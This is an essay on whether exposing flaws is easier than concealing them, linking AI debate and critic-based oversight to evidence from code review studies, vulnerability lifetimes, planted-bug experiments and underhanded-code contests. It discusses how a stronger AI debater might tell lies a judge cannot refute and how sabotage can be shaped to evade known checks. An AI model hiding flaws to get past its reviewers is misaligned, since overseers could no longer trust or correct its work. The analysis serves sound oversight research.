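# Is it easier to find errors than to hide them? The evidence from code, contests, proofs and audits

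## What does it mean to say that finding errors is easier than hiding them?

Adversarial oversight is a family of proposals for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check on their own. Each proposal rewards one system for exposing flaws in the work of another. For example, a company whose AI model writes software might train a second model to look for bugs in that software and report them to an engineer. This helps only if exposing a flaw is easier than concealing one. Otherwise the second model misses the worst flaws, or cannot convince the engineer that they exist, and the engineer approves bad code with more confidence than before. Programmers, mathematicians, scientific reviewers and auditors have long looked for other people's errors, including errors hidden on purpose, so evidence on this assumption exists well outside AI research.

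The best-known statement of the assumption is the claim in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a proposal from the AI company OpenAI, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In a debate, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge, typically a person who knows less than either system, decides who won. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues rest the usefulness of debate on their claim, but they say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that training will push both debaters towards honesty, because lies will lose. Simpler schemes use a single critic, a person or model that points out flaws in another's work, and leave the judge to decide whether the criticism is right.

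Later work still treats the claim as a hypothesis. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) ties it to a strict rule in the original proposal, under which the judge automatically votes against a debater caught in a lie. Under that rule, if lies are in fact easier to refute, the best strategy is never to lie. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical study, starts from the opposite possibility, that misleading arguments let a compelling lie beat the correct answer in some debates, and tries to work out when debate tracks the truth.

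The claim can be proved mathematically for at least one kind of question. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose that Alice, one of two debaters, states a false count of the primes below a million. She must also say how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. Because her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime and declares a winner, using only addition, subtraction and that one test. The example illustrates a theorem that, with a judge who can do only quick computations, perfectly played debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount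 of memory, however long it takes.

However, the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is false. Real critics have to search for errors, and Irving and colleagues say the mathematics is only an analogy. They also concede that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. They consider letting each debater see the other's internal computations, which they expect would make deliberate lies trivial to discover "if not to refute". A debater might therefore discover a lie but be unable to refute it in front of a judge.

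### Four different tasks

Discussions of the claim often fail to separate four tasks: making an error, hiding it, finding it, and convincing a judge that it is there. An AI model writing payment software for a bank can easily make an error, for example by misjudging how a sum rounds. This is an accidental error, meaning a mistake its author did not know about. A planted error is a mistake that someone puts in on purpose, whether to deceive reviewers or to test them. Hiding an error is harder than making one, because the flaw has to get past the tests and reviewers that the bank actually uses while the rest of the code still works.

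Finding is the reviewer's search for a flaw, which begins without any knowledge of where the flaw is or whether there is one. Even a capable reviewer may not find it. For example, an obfuscated argument is a false argument with so many plausible steps that no party can locate the flawed one.

Convincing the judge that a flaw exists is often much easier than finding it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gave the example of a critic who names an input and the line of code that mishandles it. An engineer can confirm that bug far more easily than discover it. Such an input is a checkable counterexample, evidence that settles the matter for anyone who checks it. Not every flaw has one, however. Leike agreed with a questioner that the proof of a bug can be a complicated test case, which may itself contain errors and need another assistant to check it.

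When the judge can't check a claim by running something, the judge's own limits matter more. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They also imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the first mistake is in a certain lemma, Bob defends the lemma, and the two narrow their disagreement to a single small inference. The judge may still not understand the terms in that inference. Irving and colleagues leave open whether people can judge such steps reliably.

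Refuting a lie requires both finding the error and convincing a judge of it, so evidence about only one of these cannot establish the 2018 claim. An experiment in which engineers confirm bugs that someone else pointed out is evidence about convincing, while one in which they search unaided is evidence about finding. A critic who wants to win can also try to convince a judge of an error that does not exist, so any test of critics has to measure that risk too.

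### Checking a solution and catching a deception

People who expect the finder to have the advantage often start from puzzles. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Computer scientists study this gap as the P versus NP problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find, but no one has proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that they differ at 96% in November 2026, just after AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

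Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show whether hiders or finders have the advantage. The puzzle-solver wants the checker to succeed, and the completed grid is all the evidence the checker needs. Someone who hides a flaw in a program is in effect claiming that the program works properly on every input, which no single example can establish. The finder can refute that claim with one input on which the program fails. So the conjecture that P and NP differ fits well with the idea that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the flaw, and if anything it suggests that some of these searches are hopeless, like the ones encryption depends on.

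Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life, with cryptography as an exception. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Buyers compare smartphones they could not build, and employers judge their staff's work in a fraction of the time it takes to do. Leike's most specific evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

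That figure is weaker support than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. More importantly, agreement doesn't show that the committees found errors, since two committees that overlook the same flaw also agree.

Wei (2025) takes a more mixed view in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Others can take longer to check. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet is quick to propose but takes years to test. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking faster. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, but a reviewer with a good set of test cases can check any submission in moments. Wei counts a website like Instagram among the easy cases, because it takes engineers years to build but any layperson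 can quickly see that it works. However, a layperson can quickly check only visible features, such as whether the pages load. They have no quick way to tell whether the site leaks passwords, so someone trying to hide an error would choose that kind.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (Wentworth, 2022) argues most directly against the general principle. NP problems are by definition ones whose solutions are easy to verify, so an intuition formed on them doesn't show that verification is easier in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop, although writing a program that does is trivial.

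Paul Christiano, one of the three proposers of debate, replied in the comments that this matters little for delegating work. A customer who receives a program with unclear behaviour can send it back and ask for one that is obviously fine. Wentworth answered that this fails against an adversary, who will look for programs that seem obviously fine but are not. In Wentworth's view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every problem, and catching fraud is easier than committing it only because nobody expects investigators to catch most of it. Christiano granted much of this, agreeing that an attacker can put all the effort into one spot while a defender has to cover everything, and that proving arbitrary software secure is much harder than writing secure software. But he held that delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching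 fraud, and that it is easy in practice to verify a correct claim that some code has a security problem. AI critics could supply such claims.

Another commenter asked what this achieves. If a critic keeps reporting flaws and the programmers keep fixing them, they never have reason to believe that no flaws remain. Technicalities aside, this seems to me the strongest point against relying on confirmation alone.

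[Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above came out garbled. It should read: "Confirming flaws one at a time shows that those flaws were real, and leaves open how many the critic missed."]

The value of a critic that misses some errors depends on the stakes. A firm that can survive some bad code gains from a critic that catches half of it, but in software that controls a power station, even one missed flaw may be too many. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces much of his wider disagreement with Christiano to whether verification is generally easy, because delegation is broadly workable if it is.

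Leike's own caveats reduce the disagreement between the camps. In the 2022 essay, Leike warns that work built to fool the evaluator may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work, and that if reviewers dare not run a suspicious program, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) is more optimistic about alignment overall, partly because researchers can still read and understand what their models produce, but reports little progress on hard tasks without a clear standard of success.

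### Measuring detection

Comparing evidence from such different fields requires a few common measures. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds. A false alarm is a report of an error where there is none, and the false-alarm rate is the share of error-free items that receive one. The base rate is the share of reviewed items that contain an error. Reviewer-hours are the hours that reviewers spend on a review. Time to discovery is the time from when an error is introduced to when someone notices it. Averages of this time are too short because they leave out errors that nobody has noticed yet.

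A high detection rate can go with a flood of false alarms. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Suppose that 1 item in 100 is flawed, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the flawed items but also flags 5% of the sound ones. Among 10,000 items the reviewer flags 80 of the 100 flawed ones and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, are real. The same reviewer looks very different at other base rates:

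| Base rate | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

Experimenters often make half of their items flawed for convenience, and a critic that does well on such a set may be close to useless where flaws are rare. At a base rate of 1%, someone has to investigate about seven alarms for each real flaw. Requiring the critic to supply a checkable counterexample helps, because a judge can run the program on that input and dismiss the alarm within minutes if the program handles it correctly.

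Calculating the detection rate requires knowing how many errors there were, so researchers often plant some. Leike's talk describes a version in which experimenters take a real answer from an AI model, insert a subtle flaw, and show evaluators either the original or the altered answer at random. Comparing evaluators who have an AI assistant with those who do not then shows whether the assistant helps. An audience member objected that evaluators might notice traces of the alteration rather than the flaw itself, and Leike agreed that removing such clues could be difficult. Leike also noted that people who insert flaws may choose ones that are easy to find.

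Planted and accidental errors need separate counts because they occur in different places. Accidental errors occur where authors are careless or confused. Experimenters plant test errors wherever they think to put them, while a deceiver plants errors where they expect nobody to look. A detection rate that pools all three kinds describes none of them, and a high rate for accidental errors gives little assurance that reviewers would find a deceiver's errors.

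Records of real deception have a worse gap, because they contain only the deceptions that failed. Imagine 100 frauds, of which 60 are crude and 40 skilful, and investigators who catch 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the skilful ones. They catch 54 crude frauds and 4 skilful ones. Anyone who studies these 58 known cases will conclude that fraud is nearly always crude, and will have no record of the other 42. Wentworth made this point against Christiano, arguing that people would mostly miss flaws that are very hard to verify even if such flaws were common, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare.

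Christiano's answer was to look for cases that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise, in fields where the truth can also be established another way. For example, if two people disagree about whether a program has a vulnerability, one of them can settle it by attacking the program.

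## How many bugs do code reviewers miss when nobody is hiding them?

In a code review, one programmer reads another's code and reports any problems. In the 1970s this was a formal inspection that included a meeting. Most organisations now use a lighter process, in which a colleague reads a submitted change on screen and comments on it before it joins the shared code.

In the experiments below, reviewers work alone on code with known bugs, which are either planted or the programmer's own recorded mistakes. Nobody tries to disguise the bugs, unlike in the Pvote experiment, where reviewers of voting software looked for deliberately hidden bugs.

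### Half the bugs in a short program

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) had 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors look for bugs in four short programs. The programs contained 34 known bugs, most of them mistakes made by the people who wrote the programs. Each participant examined three programs, using a different method for each: reading the code and comparing it with the specification, testing the program against the specification without seeing the code, and writing tests that ran every line. On average, participants found 50% of the bugs in a program, though individual results ranged from none to all of them.

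The professionals also found 50% of the bugs on average, but they believed they had found 75%. Reading the code worked best for them, catching 16 percentage points more of the bugs than testing did, even though they had more practice at testing and the code had no comments. Among the students, reading had no clear advantage over testing against the specification.

Basili and Selby also recorded the tests that people ran, which made 68% of the bugs visible in the program's output. The testers reported only 70% of those visible bugs. An input that makes a program fail is therefore not always enough to expose a bug, because someone also has to notice that the output is wrong. So a useful critic would also state what the program should have done.

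Experience helped a little. The eight most senior professionals, who averaged 15 years in the job, found more bugs than their colleagues, but across all 74 people the correlation between years of experience and bugs found was only 0.22. Spending longer on the search made no measurable difference. The choice of program mattered far more. The professionals found about 75% of the bugs in a 147-line set of list-handling routines and about 28% of those in a 365-line database program. Length may be part of the reason, but its effect cannot be isolated because the two programs also did very different things.

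### Telling reviewers what to look for

More recent experiments are closer to everyday code review. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) asked 146 people, most of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review a change of about 140 lines to software that manages employees' holidays. Some were shown code with an SQL injection, a textbook security flaw that lets an attacker insert database commands into an ordinary input. The others were shown code with a chance to cheat the system, because it accepted a negative number that would unfairly benefit the user. Both flaws come from failing to check input and can be removed with the same kind of fix, yet 65% of the reviewers shown the SQL injection found it, compared with only 21% of those shown the negative-number flaw.

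The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative-number flaw did. Eight of the others said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability. Nobody took a second look without a warning, so part of the improvement may have come from looking twice.

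*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) avoided that problem by giving separate groups different instructions from the start. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code that registered users on a website. The code had two flaws. It protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly, and it wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred. One group received no special instructions, and another was told that the researchers were interested in security problems. The table shows how many reviewers found each flaw in the two experiments, before any second look.

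| Flaw | Told to look for security problems? | Found by | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | No | 52 of 80 | 65% |
| Negative number (2021) | No | 14 of 66 | 21% |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | No | 7 of 33 | 21% |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | Yes | 25 of 41 | 61% |
| Password in log file (2022) | No | 1 of 33 | 3% |
| Password in log file (2022) | Yes | 19 of 41 | 46% |

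One short instruction had a very large effect, raising the detection rate for the two flaws together from 12% to 54%, a little over four times as high. The paper describes instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of detection rates.

Two other groups received the same instruction plus a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions about security, and the other had seven, all relevant to the code. Both included questions that pointed to the two flaws, but neither significantly improved detection compared with the instruction alone. Years of professional experience made no significant difference either. Reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the password in the log file, but not significantly more likely to notice the outdated protection.

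Several reviewers without instructions said they had been concentrating on other things, and one admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". An instruction can correct that. But instructed reviewers who missed the outdated protection most often said they lacked the knowledge or experience to recognise it, which an instruction can't supply.

Reviewers at work may not find flaws at these rates. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and their only reward was a five-dollar donation to charity, so professionals reviewing their own team's software might do better. But every change in the experiment contained security flaws. A reviewer who hears the same reminder before hundreds of changes, most of them harmless, may soon stop paying attention to it. The reminder also helps only with the kind of problem it names, and an organisation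 usually doesn't know which kind a change contains.

### Adding more reviewers

Several reviewers may find more between them than the best of them finds alone. In the 2022 experiment, 55 of the 150 reviewers found the password in the log file, 80 found the outdated protection and 92 found at least one of the two, so 43 found both. On average, a single reviewer found 45% of the flaws. Of two reviewers drawn at random, the better one would have found 67% on average, and the two together would have found 69%. With five reviewers, the figures are 91% for the best and 94% for the group.

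With only two flaws to find, the other reviewers could add little to the best reviewer's report, so the combined reports barely beat it. The gap would probably be wider in a program with dozens of bugs. Combining reports is still useful here because nobody knows beforehand which reviewer will do best, and the combined reports include that person's findings.

Extra reviewers help much less when a flaw is hard to notice. If each reviewer has a probability *p* of finding a flaw and they work independently, the probability that at least one of *n* reviewers finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the rates from the 2021 experiment, five reviewers would catch the SQL injection more than 99% of the time and the negative-number flaw about 70% of the time. Five uninstructed reviewers from the 2022 experiment would have only a 14% chance of catching the password in the log file, and it would take about 20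 to match a single reviewer with the security instruction. The estimate of 20 is very rough, since only one uninstructed reviewer found the flaw, but it suggests that directing one reviewer's attention can help more than adding many uninstructed reviewers.

The formula also overestimates how many bugs real teams find. Colleagues who learned the same habits tend to miss the same bugs, so a fifth reviewer who shares those habits will find fewer new bugs than one who doesn't.

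### Do many eyes make bugs shallow?

Supporters of open-source software often argue that it is safer because anyone can read the code. The writer Eric Raymond called this idea Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. It holds that with enough people looking, every bug is easy for someone. Research on whether extra reviewers make software more secure has had mixed results. Braz and colleagues cite several studies that found a benefit and one that contradicts them. The contradicting study, *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014), examined Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is built.

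Another test of the argument is how long vulnerabilities remain in public code before someone fixes them. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated this for more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 well-known open-source projects. The average was about four years (1,501 days), and the median was just under three years. Project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium to nearly nine in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, 2023) studied a different sample and found that half of the vulnerabilities stayed unfixed for more than a year.

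The flaw lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured closely follow an exponential distribution for about the first 5,000 days. In such a distribution, the chance that someone finds and fixes a flaw in the coming year does not depend on how long it has already survived. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, so that chance is about 22%, whether the flaw is a week or ten years old. The data also include only flaws that someone eventually found. A long period in public view is therefore weak evidence that a particular piece of code is sound.

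The situation did not clearly improve over the period Alexopoulos and colleagues studied. The average age of the vulnerabilities that developers fixed rose by about 43 days each year. They think it less likely that this happened because developers were introducing fewer new flaws and clearing out the old ones, since that should have changed the shape of the distribution of ages, which stayed exponential. Modern fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to make it fail, has uncovered thousands of bugs in Linux, but they saw no effect on how long Linux vulnerabilities lasted.

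Ordinary bugs tend to disappear sooner. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) analysed 125,183 bugs in the kernel, or core, of Linux, using labels that developers add to a fix to identify the change that caused the bug. The median lifetime was about eight months and the average 2.1 years, but 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years. Race conditions, which cause failures only when events happen in an unlucky order, averaged 5.1 years. One memory leak lasted 19 years. Reproducing it required running a particular stress test in a loop for about 20 minutes, which apparently nobody had done. Once someone did, other developers could confirm the bug by running the same test.

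Qu also reports that the share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, though some of it may be real. The 0% for 2010 is hard to believe, and is most likely because developers were not yet labelling their fixes in this way. The 2022 figure will also fall as people find more of that year's bugs, because these will add to the total but not to the number found within a year.

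The most recent evidence on vulnerabilities comes from curl, a widely used open-source data transfer tool. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, traces every confirmed vulnerability to the change that introduced it. In *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024), he reported that 161 vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of 2,583 days, a little over seven years. They lasted that long despite constant scrutiny from outside researchers, years of non-stop fuzzing and enough automated testing to keep nine machines busy around the clock. Stenberg proposed amending Linus's Law to "given enough eyeballs and time".

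By July 2025 the median age of reported curl vulnerabilities had fallen to about six years, according to *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025), while the average was about eight. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Stenberg suggested that if bug-finding tools are close to finding everything, newly reported vulnerabilities should get younger until only recent mistakes remain. The average was still eight years in 2026, when Stenberg, posting as bagder, announced a flaw that had survived for almost 25. But an average over the project's whole history moves slowly, so a recent improvement might not show up in it.

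The number of discoveries has not fallen either. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg announced that a single release in October 2026 would fix 22 vulnerabilities. In all of 2016, still curl's record year as of mid-2025, the project fixed 24, partly because of a security audit. Some of the 22 may be recent mistakes. But people were still finding many vulnerabilities in curl after more than two decades of public scrutiny, so its openness had not been enough to expose them early.

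## Can reviewers find bugs that were hidden on purpose?

The flaw that lasted almost 25 years in curl was an accident. Someone who plants a bug can put it in a part of the program that reviewers tend to skip, and can run the project's tests beforehand to make sure they pass. But the attacker's code must do one specific wrong thing while appearing to do the right thing, as Wheeler (2020) points out in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government. That requirement doesn't apply to accidental bugs.

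### Three bugs in 100 lines

One of the few controlled experiments comes from research on voting machines. Ka-Ping Yee, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote Pvote, a voting program meant to be as secure and as easy to check as possible, and asked experts to review it. To test the reviewers, Yee and David Wagner, a Berkeley computer scientist, put three bugs into a 100-line region of the code, according to Yee's 2007 dissertation. They considered one bug easy to find, one medium and one hard.

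The reviewers had far more help than people usually get when reviewing code. In a message reproduced in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), Wagner explains that they knew which 100 lines to search and that these contained at least one bug. They had a description of the program's design and a detailed explanation of why its creators believed it was secure. They could also question Yee, who told them to treat the creators as adversaries who might lie. But to save time, Yee and Wagner promised to answer honestly any factual question the reviewers could have checked themselves, such as what a piece of code does when it runs.

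The reviewers spent about 20 hours in total on the task. One found the easy and medium bugs within about 70 minutes, but nobody found the hard one.

Three bugs are too few to give a meaningful detection rate, but a single reviewer who stopped after 70 minutes would have found as many of them as the whole group did in 20 hours. That reviewer would have had good reason to stop, having found two bugs after being told there was at least one. Basili and Selby likewise saw no measurable benefit from longer searches for accidental bugs.

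The effort would also be hard to repeat on a larger program. The group spent about one reviewer-hour on every five lines. At that pace, a program of 50,000 lines would take 10,000 reviewer-hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person, and the reviewers might still miss the worst bug.

Afterwards the reviewers commented on fatigue, distrust of an author they could talk to, and their motivation once they knew a bug existed. All three matter for ordinary reviews. Close reading is tiring, and most reviewers have other work to do. An author who answers questions can save them hours, but a dishonest one can use the answers to steer them away from the flaw. Ordinary reviewers also don't know that there is a bug to find. Braz and colleagues found that just mentioning security raised detection about fourfold, and the Pvote reviewers had a much stronger prompt.

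The experiment made hiding bugs harder than usual in one respect. Wagner notes that Yee had designed Pvote to be secure, and the bugs came afterwards. An attacker who writes a whole program can shape all of it around the flaw. But Yee and Wagner knew the program better than most attackers would. They also chose a bug that would survive the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast at least one trial vote for each candidate and check the totals.

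Reviewers did better in a class exercise at Rice University a few years earlier. Pairs of graduate students planted malicious changes in a voting program of about 2,000 lines, and two other pairs then audited each altered version. All but one of the changes were found by at least one pair, and about two-thirds were found by both, so a single pair caught roughly 80% on average. But the code was clean and well commented, and the students already knew the original program, so a change could stand out just because it was unfamiliar. Some students also found a change but misjudged what it did, and a reviewer who can't explain the harm would struggle to persuade an election official to reject the program.

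### What contests in underhanded code can prove

Underhanded code is source code written to look correct while doing something harmful. Programmers have held contests since 2004 to see who can write the most convincing example, and these contests have produced many more examples than the experiments have.

The earliest such contest that Wheeler found is the Obfuscated V Contest, which Daniel Horn organised around the 2004 US presidential election. Entrants wrote short programs that appeared to count votes correctly but favoured one candidate. The rules in *The Obfuscated V contest* (Horn, 2004) allowed a program to miscount all the time or only on election day, 2 November. Horn ran the second kind on 1 November to confirm that they counted correctly. The judges then read the code, picked the program that looked most correct and ran it. If it miscounted, it won; otherwise, they moved on to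 the next most convincing entry.

Running a program can't replace reading its code. For example, any official who tested a program from the election-day category the day before the election would have approved it.

Horn's contest inspired the Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. C is a widely used programming language that gives programmers a lot of control and catches few of their mistakes. The tasks included writing programs that miscounted votes, skimmed money from transactions or leaked information. Programs earned more points if they were short and readable, and if the bug was "plausibly deniable as an innocent programming error."

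That last rule rewards programmers for hiding their intent, which review cannot reveal. If a reviewer finds such a bug, the programmer can apologise, fix it and try again. The fix makes the program safer, but nobody has learned that the programmer is dishonest. A scheme that relies on punishing deception needs evidence of intent, which is much harder to obtain than evidence that the code is wrong.

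The 2013 Underhanded C Contest asked for code that measures how closely two people are connected on a social network, with a bug that would give the programmer access to strangers' accounts. More than 40 people entered, and the winning program had only 54 lines. According to the contest's *The 2013 Challenge* (2013), some entrants gave no hint about their bug, which made judging harder, and the judge admitted still being confused by one of the runners-up.

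The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risk of nuclear and other attacks, helped design the 2015 task around a real problem in arms control. Two countries agree to destroy nuclear warheads, and inspectors have to confirm that each warhead is genuine. A radiation scan would show this but would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. So the countries agree on a program that compares the scan with a reference and reports only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write a comparison that normally worked correctly but accepted a fake warhead under special conditions that the country being inspected could arrange.

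The winning program, by Linus Åkesson, was about 60 lines long. Craver (2016) explains in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* that two parts of the program used different formats for the data they shared. The rest compared two scans in a standard way, so a reviewer who missed the mismatch would have found nothing else suspicious. Page Stoutland, a vice president at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, said that such a program could "let states take credit for disarmament without actually disarming". At the time, there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms-control software, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*.

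Craver received more than 40 entries, and about a third relied on the same general trick. Most of these failed to make the shortlist because they left out a safety check that experienced programmers look for, depended on contrived circumstances, or assumed that the host country could tamper with the scan data. Other entries needed a scan that no real object would produce. So even with three months and a free choice of method, many of the volunteers could not write code that was harmful, realistic and innocent-looking all at once.

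Solidity, a language for programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, has its own contest. One of its aims is to uncover faults in the design of the language (Heintel, 2022, *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022*). Wheeler reports that many entries in the first contest, in 2017, exploited the fact that programmers could reuse the names of built-in features for something else. Solidity's developers had added some warnings about this shortly before the contest began, and afterwards they used the entries to refine the language and its tools. One entry in a later round was based on a real fault in the software that translates Solidity programs into executable form. The judges liked the idea but thought that the code "would raise eyebrows" (Solidity, 2020).

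These contests show that skilled people can hide harmful behaviour in short, readable code, but not how often reviewers would catch it. Organisers mostly publicise the winners, which are the best-hidden bugs. The judges know that every entry is supposed to be malicious, and nobody can measure false alarms because there are no honest entries. The prizes are small ($1,000 in 2015), and a government or criminal group could spend far more on a single attack.

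The organisers could easily have measured detection. In 2015, Craver asked entrants to put the explanation in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without it. Solidity (2024) asked for the same in its rules, and the judges received the entries without names. If the judges had recorded their suspicions before opening the explanations, and the organisers had mixed in some honest programs, the contests would have yielded a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Craver's account of the 2015 results gives no count of the bugs that the judges found unaided.

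### Simple tools against 40 malicious programs

Horn published all the entries that the judges scored, not just the winners, so Wheeler could study them all. Wheeler, who had entered the contest in 2004, wanted to know how many of the programs would have failed a few routine checks.

The entries turned out to have much in common. Of the 40 that Wheeler analysed, 25 fell into five classes:

- misuse of macros, which replace one piece of text in a program with another before it runs (9 entries)
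- characters that look alike, such as the letter O and the digit 0 (7)
- reading or writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data (5)
- working code disguised as a comment (2)
- confusion between the symbols for assigning a value and for comparing two values (2)

Most of these are also mistakes that honest programmers make, so tools built to catch accidents might catch sabotage as well.

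Wheeler chose five countermeasures. Two were rules, one restricting macros and the other banning easily confused letters in names. Another combined colour-coded text with automatic reformatting to expose code disguised as comments. The other two were a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs and the warnings from gcc, a standard C compiler.

| Result | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
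| Caught by at least one countermeasure | 30 | 75% |
| Missed because of a fault in gcc's warnings | 1 | 2.5% |
| Not caught, but suspicious in Wheeler's judgement | 6 | 15% |
| Neither caught nor suspicious | 3 | 7.5% |

This is encouraging, because the checks take little effort and most of the entries came from people who were trying hard to fool a reader. But the 75% figure doesn't estimate how much sabotage the same checks would catch elsewhere, because Wheeler picked them after studying the samples. Wheeler acknowledges that some may call this unfair, but aimed only to show that simple, general checks can often expose underhanded code. To estimate a detection rate, someone would have to test the same five checks, unchanged, on a new collection.

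Wheeler also didn't run every check. For lack of time, Wheeler judged which entries the memory-error tool would catch from how it works, and determined whether a tool for enforcing the ban on confusing letters would find them if someone built it. Wheeler did test the compiler warnings, and found that gcc failed to warn about one program's misleading layout when it should have. Wheeler reported the fault to gcc's developer.

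A more serious limitation is that the entrants weren't trying to beat these checks. Horn's judges chose the most convincing programs by reading them, so a trick only had to fool a human reader, even if a standard tool would expose it. A real attacker who knew about the five countermeasures could run them first, discard anything they caught, and focus on the three programs that got through rather than the 30 that didn't. Wheeler suggests keeping some countermeasures secret for this reason, and thinks further automatic checks could catch those three as well.

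Such tools may be unable to detect some underhanded code. Many winners of the Underhanded Crypto Contest, which began in 2014, relied on technical weaknesses in the encryption methods rather than on quirks of a programming language. Wheeler concludes that specialists have to review such code in depth. Similarly, in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers told to look for security flaws still missed the outdated password protection, often because they didn't know enough to recognise it.

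Wheeler measured the five checks only on malicious programs, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. That rate could matter a great deal because sabotage is rare. If 1 change in 10,000 is malicious, checks that catch 75% of malicious changes but also flag 5% of honest ones would flag about 670 honest changes for each malicious one they caught.

However, a project can refuse code that breaks its rules and ask for a clearer version, instead of investigating every objection. Rewriting the code takes an honest programmer a few minutes. Some safety-critical industries already work this way. Wheeler discusses MISRA C, a set of rules from the car industry. Its defenders say that a programmer may use a dangerous feature only if it is necessary and safe, and if a colleague can quickly be convinced of both. This resembles Christiano's suggestion of sending unclear programs back, and it moves the burden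 from the reviewer to the author. Wentworth's objection still applies, though, since Åkesson's program looked obviously fine.

### Knowing that a program is malicious is not enough

Horn published a one-sentence explanation of how each program cheated. When Wheeler looked for the responsible lines, four of the explanations were wrong, misleading or impossible to match to the published code. According to one, the program cheated with a pair of lookalike characters, but the miscount came from a calculation elsewhere in the program. Another described a trick that did not appear in the published program, so Wheeler left that entry out, and the analysis covers 40 programs rather than 41. The third entry's trick depended on an instruction to gcc that Horn had not published with the code. The fourth explanation was probably right but worded so loosely that it seemed to refer to something else.

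Some of these are failures of record-keeping. But the case of the lookalike characters shows the risk of relying on a critic to explain a flaw. Horn knew that the program was malicious and found something in it that looked like the cause. A critic who stopped there would have correctly persuaded a judge that the program was malicious, but for the wrong reason, and a programmer who fixed the apparent bug would have left the real one in place. Running the repaired program on some sample votes would have revealed that it was still wrong. So a checkable counterexample is useful even after someone has identified an apparent bug, because it shows whether the repair works.

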